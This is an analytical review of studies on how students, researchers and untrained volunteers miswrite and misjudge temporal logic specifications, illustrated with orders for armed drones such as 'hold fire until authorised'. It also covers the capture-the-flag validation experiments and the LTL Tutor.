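The 2022 code book has eleven labels. The table covers the five that matter most for orders about weapons and gives the number of answers that showed each one, first for the 57 second-round students and then for the 29 researchers. The student counts are out of 285 written formulas, 285 readings and 513 traces, and the researcher counts are out of 58, 87 and 116.

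| Misconception | Writing | Reading | Traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit G | 47 / 7 | 13 / 5 | 3 / 0 |
| Implicit F | 10 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Weak until | 2 / 0 | 26 / 2 | 29 / 2 |
| Exclusive until | 0 / 0 | 15 / 1 | 9 / 1 |
| Bad state index | 11 / 3 | 18 / 3 | 7 / 1 |

Implicit G is the error of leaving out an "always" (G) that the formula needs, or reading in one that isn't there. Take the order "no release without authorisation", with r for "a weapon is released" and a for "authorisation is in force". The correct formula is G(r implies a). An author who writes only "r implies a" restricts only the first step of the mission, because a formula without a temporal operator applies only to the step at which it is evaluated. A drone that doesn't fire at that step satisfies the formula, even if it later fires without authorisation.

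A synthesis tool would accept this formula without warning and could then plan a release at any later step, authorised or not. Whether it does so depends on the rest of the specification. If another formula requires the destruction of a target, a tool that looks for the quickest plan need not wait for authorisation. The mistake in this formula was the most common writing error in all three later rounds, and it appears in over a third of the students' wrong formulas. It usually makes a specification too permissive, and tools do not warn about errors of that kind.

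Implicit F is the same kind of error with "eventually". In one trace question, students saw a panel whose red light is off at first and on afterwards, and had to decide whether this satisfied the formula "Red". It doesn't, because the light is off at the first step. Students who said yes had read the formula as "eventually Red".

The effect of a missing operator depends on where it belongs in the formula. The order "destroy the target at some point" is F t. Without the F, the formula requires the target to be destroyed at the first step, which no plan can achieve, so somebody investigates. The order "if the drone fires at any point, its camera must record throughout" is "F r implies G c". Without the F, it becomes "r implies G c", which requires recording only if the drone fires at the first step. A plan that leaves the camera off for the whole flight and fires at step 40 would satisfy this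 formula.

The "weak until" misconception is the belief that x U y doesn't require y to happen. Someone who holds it would think that a drone that never receives authorisation (a) and never fires (r) satisfies (not r) U a, when it actually violates it. If a person controls the authorisation, synthesis fails and the author learns that something is wrong. But if the planner can make a true by its choice of route, it does so, and the author may never find out.

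Researchers make this mistake too. Czepa and colleagues give (not activity 2) U activity 1 as a correct formula for the rule that activity 2 "must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". The rule is satisfied if neither activity happens, but the formula requires activity 1 to happen eventually. Their formal definition of "until" includes this requirement, but in their plain-English table of operators they write only that the first condition must last "at least until" the second becomes true.

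The way people learn LTL may contribute to errors with "until". Greenman and colleagues' tests used four temporal operators, including strong until but not weak until. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) likewise defines weak until only as an abbreviation. Someone without that abbreviation has to write "hold fire until authorised" as "((not r) U a) or G(not r)", a form the English doesn't readily suggest.

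Exclusive until is the mistaken belief that x U y requires x to become false when y becomes true. In the hold-fire formula (not r) U a, r means that a weapon is released and a means that release is authorised. A commander with this misconception would read the formula as an order to shoot on authorisation, because "not r" becomes false only when a weapon is released. The formula doesn't require a release, so synthesis can return a plan in which authorisation comes and the drone flies home with its weapons. The formula that requires a release at the moment of authorisation is (not r) U (r and a). Greenman and colleagues saw this misconception only when people read formulas or judged traces, never when they wrote formulas.

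The most dangerous misreading of the hold-fire formula is to think that it still forbids unauthorised fire after authorisation has lapsed, and none of these labels quite describes that error. The formula allows such fire, so a synthesised plan may include it. The closest error in the data appears in a handful of answers that treat the right side of an "until" as if it contained an "always", so that the awaited condition, once true, had to stay true. An officer who assumes that authorisation lasts has no reason to look for a lapse. The 2022 counts are too small to show how common this assumption is.

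Bad state index means putting a correct condition at the wrong step. The 2022 code book gives the example of writing "(x U y) and F z" when the correct formula is "x U (y and F z)". The same error could occur with the order "stay outside the zone until authorised, then release a weapon", where z stands for "the drone is inside the zone", a for authorisation and r for release. The intended formula is "(not z) U (a and F r)", which requires a release at or after authorisation. The faulty formula, "((not z) U a) and F r", accepts a release at any step from the first onwards. A drone with a long-range weapon could satisfy it by firing from outside the zone and receiving authorisation ten minutes later. The intended formula still allows an additional, earlier release. To forbid that, the author also has to put "not r" on the left side of the "until".

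### Other errors, including some by specialists

The 2024 catalogue calls this last error "implicit prefix". The writer describes how the trace should end but forgets to restrict what comes before. Experts made this error in both studies. When asked to write that a light is on exactly once, many participants wrote F(Red and X G(not Red)), which means that at some point Red is on and is never on again. This formula allows Red to go on and off beforehand. In 2022, twelve students in the second round, three in the fourth and two formal-methods researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. In the follow-up, it accounts for 24 wrong answers from 14 people, and eight of those answers came from the symposium.

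The military version of this error is writing "release exactly one weapon" as F(r and X G(not r)), which requires only that there be a last release. A plan that drops six bombs satisfies it, because no release follows the sixth. The correct formula is (not r) U (r and X G(not r)), which also forbids the drone from releasing a weapon before that one. I find this the most worrying error, since the wrong formula looks reasonable, specialists write it, and it allows more force than the order does.

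Beginners also tend to think that "next" covers the steps in between. For the sentence about the red light not staying on for three states in a row, 11 of the US students' answers were G(not X X X Red). Using r for release, an author might make the same mistake with "do not fire at three steps in a row" and write G(not X X X r). This formula forbids every release from the fourth step onwards but leaves the first three steps free. Synthesis could therefore produce a plan that fires only at steps one, two and three, which the order prohibits. The correct formula is G(not(r and X r and X X r)).

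Several people also put an "always" inside an "until", as in "always Red until not Red". An officer might well write "always hold fire until authorised" as G(not r) U a, where r is release and a is authorisation. If authorisation isn't in force at the first step, G(not r) has to hold from that step, so the drone can never fire, even after clearance arrives. If authorisation is in force at the first step, the formula is already satisfied and doesn't restrict firing at all.

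Greenman and colleagues themselves seem to have made a mistake about a formula of this kind. In 2022 they described G(Red) U (not Red) as unsatisfiable, but by the definition in their appendix, any trace in which Red is off at the first step satisfies it, because there are then no earlier steps at which the left side must hold.

Missions that end cause further errors. In the three finite-trace data sets, the most frequent error label, given to 31 answers, was for requiring too many or too few steps. For example, the order "after every release, transmit a report at the next step" might be written as G(r implies X t). In LTLf no step follows the last one, so this formula forbids a release at the last step. That restriction may be sensible, but it isn't in the order. In six answers, people made the reverse mistake of trying to write "in the final state" in LTL, whose traces have no final state.

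The trace questions seem easier, at least for trained people. But Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 answers and found that participants did worse on traces that violate a formula than on traces that satisfy it. Recognising violations is the more important skill when the specification is for a weapon.

### Mistakes that begin in English

Some errors may come from the software's syntax rather than from misunderstanding the logic. The software used in the second round of the 2022 study used the keyword "after" for the "next" operator. Some students used "after" as they would in English, to join two events, and wrote "Red after (not Red)" to say that one follows the other. The software silently inserted an "and" between the two parts and accepted a formula that meant something else. Greenman and colleagues changed the keyword to "next_state", apparently with some success, and the maintainers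 of the modelling language Alloy agreed to stop inserting "and" between terms on the same line.

Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (2025), looked for this kind of influence in the 2022 data. He used the wrong formulas from the researchers and from the students who thought aloud, since those groups saw the reworded questions. For each one he asked whether it would have been closer to correct if the English sentence had carried a different unstated meaning. He found such an explanation for 12 of 25 student mistakes and 12 of 15 expert mistakes. (The published percentages imply 26 and 16 mistakes, one more in each group.)

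The largest category, with ten student mistakes and eight expert ones, involves what linguists call habitual sentences. "The drone will break off its attack when the link drops" can describe either a standing rule or one occasion that the speaker expects. In LTL the standing rule needs the "always" operator, G, as in G(l implies X b), where l means that the link is down and b that the drone breaks off. Someone with one occasion in mind may leave the "always" out.

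This explains only part of the error, though. "l implies X b" applies to a link that is down at the first step, but an officer who expected the link to drop once, somewhere over the target, would want the formula to apply at that moment.

Gordon's second category is "and" used to mean "and then". In "release one weapon and hold fire", the release comes first. One researcher's answer about the red light had the structure (not r) U (r and G(not r)), which leaves out the "next" needed to start the hold one step later. If r is the release, this formula requires a release and no release at the same step, so the writer will discover the mistake when no plan can satisfy it. Other mistakes with "and" give no such warning because a plan can satisfy the formula. If someone writes "obtain authorisation and release the weapon" as "F a and F r", synthesis may schedule the release before the authorisation.

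The same thing happens with "if" and "once", because in English the consequence often happens after the condition. Gordon found two student mistakes of this kind. The order "once you have released a weapon, hold fire" could be written as G(r implies G(not r)), where r means that a weapon is released. This formula forbids every release, including the first, because the hold applies at the step of the release itself. The drone would never shoot, and the commander might not discover why until the mission.

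Narrative time is the habit of assuming that events happen in the order a speaker mentions them, with the "now" of the story moving forward as the story proceeds. Temporal logic has no such moving "now". An example is "once authorisation is withdrawn, disarm the weapon at the next step", with w for the withdrawal and d for "the weapon is disarmed". Following one expert's answer, an author might write "F w implies X d", expecting "next" to count from the withdrawal, but it counts from the start of the mission. If the withdrawal comes at step 50, the formula requires the weapon to be disarmed at step 2 and allows it to be armed from step 3. The correct formula is G(w implies X d).

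Gordon assigned all the mistakes to these categories himself, so there is no measure of whether a second person would agree. When he reviewed his labels several weeks later, he split one category and removed one label. He chose the categories after looking at the mistakes, and dropped any explanation that fitted only one answer. The data cover five sentences and 40 people, and both narrative-time examples came from researchers. Gordon acknowledges that some mistakes may have been random slips, and that some participants may not have been native English speakers.

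Gordon's scheme labels as habitual every mistake that Greenman and colleagues had earlier marked as implicit G, plus one more. The new label suggests a cause for these mistakes, but the written answers can't show whether the person answering misread the sentence or misunderstood the logic.

The trace questions provide a rough check because they contain no English sentence to misread. After their lecture, the US students in the 2024 study made an implicit-G error in 23 of 120 written formulas but in only one of 216 trace answers. The gap was similar among the 57 students of 2022, who made the error in 47 of 285 formulas and three of 513 trace answers. This pattern is consistent with people knowing that a formula without "always" covers a single step, but forgetting the "always" when they translate from English. It is weak support for Gordon, since the trace questions weren't designed to detect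 this error and might have missed it. Before their lecture, students in the same US course made 13 such errors on traces, so complete beginners probably misunderstand the logic as well.

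## Whether people can tell that a specification permits a bad outcome

An officer who approves a mission has to decide whether the formula allows any unacceptable outcome, without being given a trace to judge. Judging traces was the easiest task in Greenman and colleagues' studies.

A specification is fit to approve if every possible trace that satisfies it is acceptable, so a single unacceptable one makes it unfit. However many acceptable traces a reader finds, another might be unacceptable. Checking them all is infeasible even in a toy problem. A robot that can step in four directions or stand still has 5^30, or about 10^21, possible sequences of moves over 30 steps. The reader has to look for gaps in the formula instead.

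### Finding a winning plan and missing a losing one

Take a grid seven columns wide and five rows high. A robot starts in the bottom left corner, at x = 1 and y = 1, and wins if it reaches a flag in the bottom right corner, at x = 7 and y = 1. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. A hostile robot stands still at x = 4 and y = 4 and tags anything that enters one of the eight squares around it, in which case the mission fails. It can't reach the bottom two rows. The specification, in STL, is:

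F[0, 12](x = 7 and y = 1) and G[0, 6](y ≤ 2)

The specification requires the robot to be at the flag at some step from 0 to 12 and to stay in the bottom two rows from step 0 to step 6. A natural way to check the specification is to imagine the robot following it.

| Plan | At the flag by step 12? | In the bottom two rows to step 6? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight along the bottom row | Yes, at step 6 | Yes | Wins |
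| Go up to the second row, along it, then down | Yes, at step 8 | Yes | Wins |
| Wait at x = 4, y = 2 until step 6, go up one square, come back down, continue to the flag | Yes, at step 12 | Yes | The hostile robot tags it at step 7 |

The height limit ends at step 6 but the deadline is step 12, so a slow robot may go anywhere for six steps. A reader who thinks only of the direct route, on which the robot stays low throughout, may miss this and approve the specification. Almost anyone could check the third plan if they saw it written down, but it is hard to think of. Test flights might not reveal the gap either, because a planner that selects short routes would choose the first plan every time until an obstacle or some other change made a detour preferable. Extending the height limit to step 12 closes the gap.

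### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in 2023 with a grid version of capture the flag. Blue robots had to avoid red ones, reach a flag and bring it back to their home region. Each question showed a starting position and an STL specification for blue's plans, and participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, so every plan that satisfies it wins.
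- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it loses.

The "no plan" answer has to be separate because, if no plan satisfies a specification, it is trivially true that every plan satisfying it wins.

Sixty-two adults completed the experiment. Some came from an MIT pool of volunteers from the general public, and others responded to emails that the researchers sent to unaffiliated formal-methods groups. Participants learned the rules of the game and the STL notation, then did practice questions with feedback. Each then answered 30 questions drawn at random from a set of 60. They received $5 for finishing and 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the highest score.

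Participants scored 13.6 out of 30 on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers, but worse than the 50% expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the 60 specifications were valid.

The specifications were not especially long, at 17 to 49 symbols with two to four levels of nesting, and the red robots never moved. Siu and colleagues expected participants to do worse on the more complex specifications, but saw only a slight trend in that direction, which was not statistically significant.

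The researchers had also expected the raw formula to be the hardest format to use. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees, and some as English text, with the symbols turned into words, each proposition on its own line and nested parts indented. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, though participants said afterwards that they preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main obstacle. The English version of the example above has the same six-step gap as the formula, and the reader still has to notice it.

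Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that format is irrelevant, and other evidence suggests that it matters. Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, ran two experiments with 216 participants in total and found that ready-made patterns for common requirements were easier to understand than LTL. Those patterns replace the formula with a higher-level description, whereas the 2023 text format kept the formula's structure and changed only its symbols.

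### The tendency to approve

Accuracy depended heavily on whether the specification was valid. Participants were right significantly more often than wrong on valid specifications, a large effect (d = 0.82, where d is a difference measured in standard deviations), but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose, an even larger effect (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

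The evidence for a bias is that the same people, choosing from the same three options, were mostly wrong on these specifications but mostly right when the correct answer was "valid". The second figure alone would not show a bias, because a person who guesses among three options is wrong two times out of three on every kind of question. A wrong answer on one of these specifications could also have been "no plan" rather than "valid".

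A planner does not warn about a formula that permits too much, so a commander's review would matter most in these cases.

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants were "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. On this account, a participant looked for one winning plan, found it, and answered "valid", which is the error in the grid example. Siu and colleagues also cite older psychological research in which people took longer to process negative information than positive, and tended to avoid the effort. The 2023 data are consistent with both explanations and can't show which is right, because participants reported only an answer and a confidence rating.

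In their reanalysis of Greenman and colleagues' 2022 trace questions, people did worse on traces that violated the formula, which suggests that the bias towards "yes" may extend to simpler tasks, where people don't have to imagine anything. In one of the three rounds, participants' right answers on violating traces did not significantly outnumber their wrong ones. However, the questions were few and weren't designed to test for this bias, and the violating traces may have come with harder formulas.

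Siu and colleagues report that Rick Vinter and colleagues found similar habits in the 1990s among computer scientists trained in Z, a formal language for specifying software. These readers often reasoned about specifications as they would about ordinary language. For instance, they tended to treat a case as relevant because it used the same words as a rule, even where the rule didn't apply. The problem was worse when specifications referred to things in the real world, because readers then relied on what they knew about those things. Mission specifications are full of such references. An officer who reads "authorised" or "hostile" has years of associations with the word that the formula doesn't contain, though nobody has tested whether this leads officers to approve bad specifications.

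A later study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer had more favourable results for Z. Students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. They did worse as the questions moved from recognising notation to working out consequences, which is closer to what validation requires.

### Confidence and expertise

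Reviewers who make mistakes are less dangerous if they know when to ask for help, but participants in Siu and colleagues' 2023 study mostly didn't. They rated their confidence on a five-point scale after every answer and were slightly more confident when they were right. The difference was statistically significant but so small (d = 0.09) that a supervisor could not have used the ratings to pick out the wrong answers.

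Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Siu and colleagues had checked these ratings against written explanations and lowered some, because a few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. The 13 were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. With so few people, a modest difference could easily go undetected, so their high confidence is the more solid finding, especially since their scores varied widely.

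Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but the rank correlation was weak, at 0.28. Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in how often familiar and unfamiliar participants chose each of the three answers, so there was no sign that expertise made people more suspicious. They point out that formal-methods researchers rarely check specifications by hand.

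### Drawing plans before answering

If people approve a specification because they think of too few plans, one remedy is to have them produce plans themselves. Hurley and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 55 adults and a simpler game. One blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. Participants saw ten specifications, each with a map, and judged each one "valid" or "invalid".

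The specifications were longer than before, at 43 to 97 symbols, but easier to read. They used the words "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols, gave time limits in the form "from time A to time B", and left out "until". Hurley and colleagues did not translate them fully into ordinary English because Vinter had found that English encourages informal reasoning.

A control group only answered the questions. The other participants first had to draw plans on the map: three that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". In one version of this exercise, software rejected any plan that broke the specification. In the other, participants got no feedback.

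| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No drawing (control) | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Every group did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the groups did not differ significantly from one another. (The published test statistic, 0.0804, doesn't match the published p-value of 0.453, which would fit 0.804. Neither statistic is close to significant.) Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent and raised accuracy by a few points at most.

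The experiment could have missed a useful improvement. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who gave up, judging this afterwards from very short times, nonsensical plans or repeated use of a "give up" button. They separately analysed another four who talked through their reasoning aloud. That left 13 to 15 people in each group. With scores this spread out, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. The figures also describe only people who kept trying, which leaves out four of the 17 in the control group.

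The drawings are more informative than the scores. Among people who drew without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the specification. Some missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored whole parts of the formula. But when the specification was invalid, the people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it, so they had understood the rules well enough to produce correct examples. This fits the explanation that people settle for winning plans, and Hurley and colleagues suspect that the exercise may have fixed attention on a narrow set of plans. In the grid example above, a participant could have drawn three winning routes in the bottom rows and been allowed to answer "valid".

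People who correctly answered "invalid" were less likely to have drawn a plan that obeyed the specification. Some of them had evidently drawn the robot losing in a way that the formula already forbade. Their answers counted as correct, but they hadn't found the loophole and couldn't have told an engineer what to repair.

One participant described a better method. He or she imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged, and if it couldn't, checked whether it could fail by running out of time. This is a search for a counterexample, and someone using it would quickly find the losing plan in the grid example. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether lawyers and forensic accountants, whose jobs involve similar searches, are better at the task.

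Affirmation bias had a large effect in 2023 but did not clearly reappear in 2024, when accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The change from 2023 might be due to the smaller sample, the choice between only two answers, the exclusion of people who gave up, or the drawing exercise, which made "valid" the answer that took more work for two of the three groups. The size of the bias remains uncertain until someone repeats the 2023 design.

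The results on confidence were more consistent across the two studies. None of the three groups was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident overall, and experience correlated more strongly with confidence in wrong answers (0.53) than in right ones (0.32). Hurley and colleagues did not find that such experience significantly predicted accuracy, although they write that better performance supports this confidence.

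### Why 45% and 65% do not show progress

It is tempting to read the two averages as an improvement. They come from different tests.

| | Siu and colleagues, 2023 | Hurley and colleagues, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer options | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Goal of the game | Reach the flag and bring it home | Reach the goal |
| Length of specifications | 17 to 49 symbols | 43 to 97 symbols |
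| Format | Formula, text or tree | Words for the operators |
| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Participants scored 18% of the way from the guessing level to a perfect score in 2023 and 30% in 2024. The scores aren't comparable even after this adjustment for guessing. Participants in 2023 had to distinguish "no plan" from "some plan loses", so someone who recognized that the specification was bad could still be marked wrong. The 2024 average excludes people who gave up, and the games and formulas also differed between the two years.

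The control group did no drawing and still scored 62%, so the new drawing exercise can explain little of the 20-point gap between the studies. The exercise's effect is better judged within the 2024 study, where the group that drew scored 67%, not significantly more than the control group.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

These numbers could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for real operations. Limited training is the most likely reason they would be too pessimistic. Everyone was new to the task and learned it in a single session, while Hurley and colleagues note that most of the strong evidence for learning by doing comes from courses that last a semester or longer. Few participants were experts, and only seven people in the 2024 study rated their familiarity with formal methods above the midpoint of the scale.

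The artificial game probably made the task easier. The opponents never moved, the map was small, and everyone knew exactly what counted as a loss. Software could have answered every question by searching for a plan that satisfied the specification but still lost the game. Hurley and colleagues needed a goal that simple to mark the answers, and they treated it as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to write down. A commander's intention includes things nobody has stated, such as what to do about an ambulance that stops beside the target, so the search for bad outcomes has no clear boundary.

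Participants earned a little money for each correct answer and lost nothing by approving a specification that led to defeat. Siu and colleagues suggest that the prospect of punishment for failure might change how people approach the task. An officer who expects an inquiry might look harder for loopholes, though time pressure to launch, which neither experiment imposed, might make an officer less thorough.

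They also ask how often specifications are wrong in practice. In their experiment, half were wrong. Suppose instead that 95 of every 100 mission specifications are sound. An officer who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the five bad ones. After seeing so many sound specifications, the officer would have little reason to doubt the next one, and the high accuracy figure would hide the missed errors. Trials with commanders would therefore need to report separately how many bad specifications the commanders caught.

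### How rarely anyone runs such a test

The evidence is thin partly because researchers seldom look for it. Before running their experiment, Siu and colleagues searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic and terms such as "interpretable". Of the 38 they found, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science to support their approach, but none of the three built those findings into its method. None of the 25 had anyone other than its authors try to interpret the specifications. A search of one database with one set of keywords will have missed some work, but if such testing were normal practice, at least a few of the 25 should have done it.

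Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, extended the question to explainable AI as a whole. With a professional librarian, they identified 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases that suggested human testing, and 128 of those reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the total. That percentage is a minimum, because some of the 18,001 papers they didn't read may have tested people without using the expected phrases. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Three of the four authors, Suh, Hurley and Siu, also worked on the STL experiments, so this paper isn't independent of that work.

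As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of either STL experiment. The study that looks most like a rebuttal is *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), which tested 40 people recruited online. After about ten minutes of training, they used drop-down menus to describe the behaviour of a simulated car, and software turned their choices into LTLf formulas. On six questions with four options each, participants matched these descriptions to video clips or sentences. They did better than chance on all six and got about 90% right on four.

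These results show that untrained people can handle a restricted form of temporal logic when they only have to recognise one behaviour, without considering what else a description would allow. Some participants confused the car's position relative to other cars, and others tended to ignore the constraint on what happened between the start and the end of a clip. These two problems accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers. In a mission specification, constraints on what happens between the start and the end keep a drone out of a restricted zone on its way to the target.

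*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) reports a more recent user study in which a language model writes an STL formula and software restates it in English. The user accepts the restatement or asks for a change. Users accepted a formula within ten rounds in 72% of 280 sessions. A restatement can expose a wrong operator. One request said that a blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes", but the software restated one model's formula as "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", and the user corrected it.

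Acceptance differs from the measure in the STL experiments because Ye and Yin did not give users specifications with a hidden bad outcome and count how many noticed. An accurate restatement of the grid example would tell the user that the robot must reach the flag by step 12 and stay in the bottom two rows until step 6. A user with the direct route in mind could accept that restatement in the first round.

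## Whether the findings carry over to trained military commanders

No published experiment appears to have tested serving officers on writing or checking a formal mission specification. The US defence department paid for the STL experiments, and its human-research office approved the protocol of the first, but the participants were volunteers from the public and from formal-methods research groups. How far the results apply to commanders depends on how closely commanders resemble these volunteers and on how training would affect performance.

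### The people tested so far

| People tested | Training in temporal logic | Task and stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US students | From one textbook reading to four lectures and a lab | Coloured lights or a locomotive, as coursework |
| UK students | Lectures in a course on synthesis and planning | Similar questions, as homework |
| Researchers and symposium attendees | Often years of use | Similar questions, as volunteers |
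| Participants in the STL experiments | One session, though a few were experts | A grid game, with small payments for right answers |

Siu and colleagues included untrained people because they assumed that most robot users would know no formal methods. An officer on the first day of a course would probably know similarly little about formal methods.

In other respects, officers resemble the students less. An officer knows what the mission is for, and might notice a consequence that means nothing to a student looking at coloured lights. But that knowledge could also mislead the officer, since the computer scientists in the Z studies reasoned less formally when a specification referred to real things. Time pressure would probably worsen performance. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that supervising more than about three robots can substantially degrade an operator's performance, with more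 sequencing errors and slower responses.

Officers also have staffs, and nobody has tested a team. Suppose one reader catches 40% of bad specifications. Three such readers would together catch 78% if their errors were independent, but still only 40% if they all missed the same ones. In the studies of single readers, the same few misconceptions turn up in every group, which suggests that readers' errors overlap and that a second reader would probably help less than if errors were independent.

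### What courses achieve

The best result for training comes from the 2023 UK class, which got 92% of its answers right on the LTL test. These final-year and master's students had chosen a course on planning and synthesis for autonomous agents, and they took the test as homework after a lecture on LTL. The US embedded-systems students took nearly the same test after their own lecture and got about 64% right, based on the counts Greenman and colleagues publish (166 wrong answers out of 456).

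Better teaching may explain part of that gap, but the classes differed in other ways. Temporal logic was the UK students' main subject, whereas the US course could spend only a little time on it. The US students received credit for participation and could drop three homework assignments.

The 92% score also combines easy and hard questions. Students had to judge whether a trace satisfied a formula in nine of the test's 19 questions, and had to write a formula in only five. If every UK mistake had fallen on the writing questions, about 30% of the written formulas would have been wrong. The true figure is probably lower, but it can't be calculated from the overall score.

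Shortly afterwards, the same class heard a lecture on LTLf, the version of LTL for traces that end, and got 21% of the formulas they wrote on the next test wrong. LTLf uses the same symbols and differs only in how they behave at the end of a trace. An armed force that trained its officers on one planner and then bought another with slightly different definitions might see similar errors. Greenman and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to learners in industry, and they suspect that many more problems would appear in more complicated settings.

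### How the LTL Tutor works

Practice drills are a cheaper form of training than a university course. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues) describes the LTL Tutor, a free website that generates practice questions from the catalogue of known misconceptions. It is designed for learners who know some basic logic and have perhaps heard a lecture or two on LTL.

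For a translation question, the software generates a random formula with at most four propositions as the correct answer, then uses templates to turn it into an English sentence, which becomes the question. It makes the wrong options by rewriting the formula as a person with a particular misconception might have written it. Changing symbols at random would be simpler, but it produces options that nobody would choose, such as one with "and" where the English has nothing like "and". The tutor also couldn't tell why a learner chose a wrong option.

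In one worked example, if a vehicle's engine is on at any step, its headlight must be on at that step or a later one. If e means the engine is on and h means the headlight is on, the correct formula is G(e implies F h).

| Wrong option | Misconception | Where it differs from the correct formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e implies F h | Leaves out "always" | Accepts an engine that starts at step 2 with no headlight ever |
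| G(e implies h) | Leaves out "eventually" | Rejects an engine on only at step 1 with the headlight on only at step 2 |
| F(e implies h) | Confuses "always" with "eventually" | Accepts an engine that is off at step 1, then on for ever with no headlight |

If e means "authorisation is withdrawn" and h means "the weapon is disarmed", the first and third options would let a drone keep its weapon armed after a withdrawal. The second would merely require the drone to disarm it at once.

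After a wrong choice, the learner sees a trace that satisfies either the chosen formula or the correct one, but not both. The tutor keeps a running estimate of which misconceptions the learner has, giving recent mistakes more weight, and uses this estimate to choose the operators in later questions. After five wrong answers, it shows a short text that states the likely misconception and rebuts it. The designers chose five so that a misclick or a moment's inattention would not count as a misconception.

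By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 530 answers (23%) were wrong. This is lower than most of the error rates for written formulas in the earlier studies, but it isn't evidence of improvement. Choosing a formula is easier than writing one, the total includes trace questions, and the tutor is designed to give people more of what they find hard. It also collects no identifying information, so the number of novices among its users is unknown.

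The most common label, on 29% of the wrong answers, was "implicit G". One form of this misconception is to read G(x implies y) as G(x implies G y), assuming that y, once required, stays required. Let x mean "authorisation lapses at this step" and y mean "the weapon is disarmed". G(x implies y) then requires the weapon to be disarmed only at the step when authorisation lapses, and the drone may rearm it at the next step. A reader with the misconception would believe the weapon had to stay disarmed permanently. The 2022 study had too few answers of this kind to show whether people often assume that a state persists. The tutor's figure suggests that they may, although the label also covers people who leave out an "always".

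The second most common label, applied to 24% of wrong answers, covered other cases of expecting a formula to be stronger than it is. The paper's example, a learner who expects F x to behave like (not x) U x, does not illustrate this error. The two formulas are equivalent, because if x ever happens, there is a first time that it happens.

There is a similar slip in the published rule for "weak until", the misconception that matters for "hold fire until authorised". The rule turns x U y into "(x U y) and F y", which Greenman and colleagues had already noted in 2022 is equivalent to x U y. As printed, the rule cannot produce a wrong option, so a learner who thinks that "until" doesn't require the awaited event could do many exercises without the tutor detecting the misconception.

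### Whether practice with the tutor helps

The tutor's users answered about nine questions on average and got about two wrong. At most 106 could have given the five wrong answers that trigger the longer explanation, so most users never saw the part of the tutor meant to correct misconceptions.

In *Eventually, Understanding*, slides for a March 2026 seminar talk, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues asked whether learners improve. They modelled the chance of a correct answer using who the student is, how difficult the formula is, and how many questions the student has already answered. This is a sensible design, because without the first two terms, the persistence of able students or a run of easy formulas would look like learning.

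But the slides describe no comparison group. Many users take the tutor as part of a course, so even clear improvement between the first question and the thirtieth could come from lectures they attended in between. The improvement would also be measured only on the tutor's own questions, and neither kind of question requires users to judge whether some trace that satisfies the formula would be a disaster. The designers left out translation from formulas into English because they had no reliable way to mark the answers.

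The same software could probably train that skill. A formula rewritten to permit more than the original has a known loophole, and a program can generate a trace that exposes it. Nobody seems to have tried this with officers or anyone else.

### Experience compared with coursework

In the abstract for the same talk, *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad (2026) describes misconceptions as "systematic misunderstandings that persist across levels of expertise". Part of the evidence is that the symposium attendees got about a third of the formulas they wrote wrong, although they worked quickly and without tools.

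The 1990s studies of Z by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot support a slightly more hopeful view. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, years of experience with formal methods predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's better results came only from students on a course, so they don't show what experience adds.

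The 2023 STL experiment loosely fits this pattern, since participants who knew formal methods were somewhat more accurate. Education also significantly predicted correct answers in the main statistical model, but its simple correlation with the score was not significant. Siu and colleagues did not examine education further because a master's degree can be in any field.

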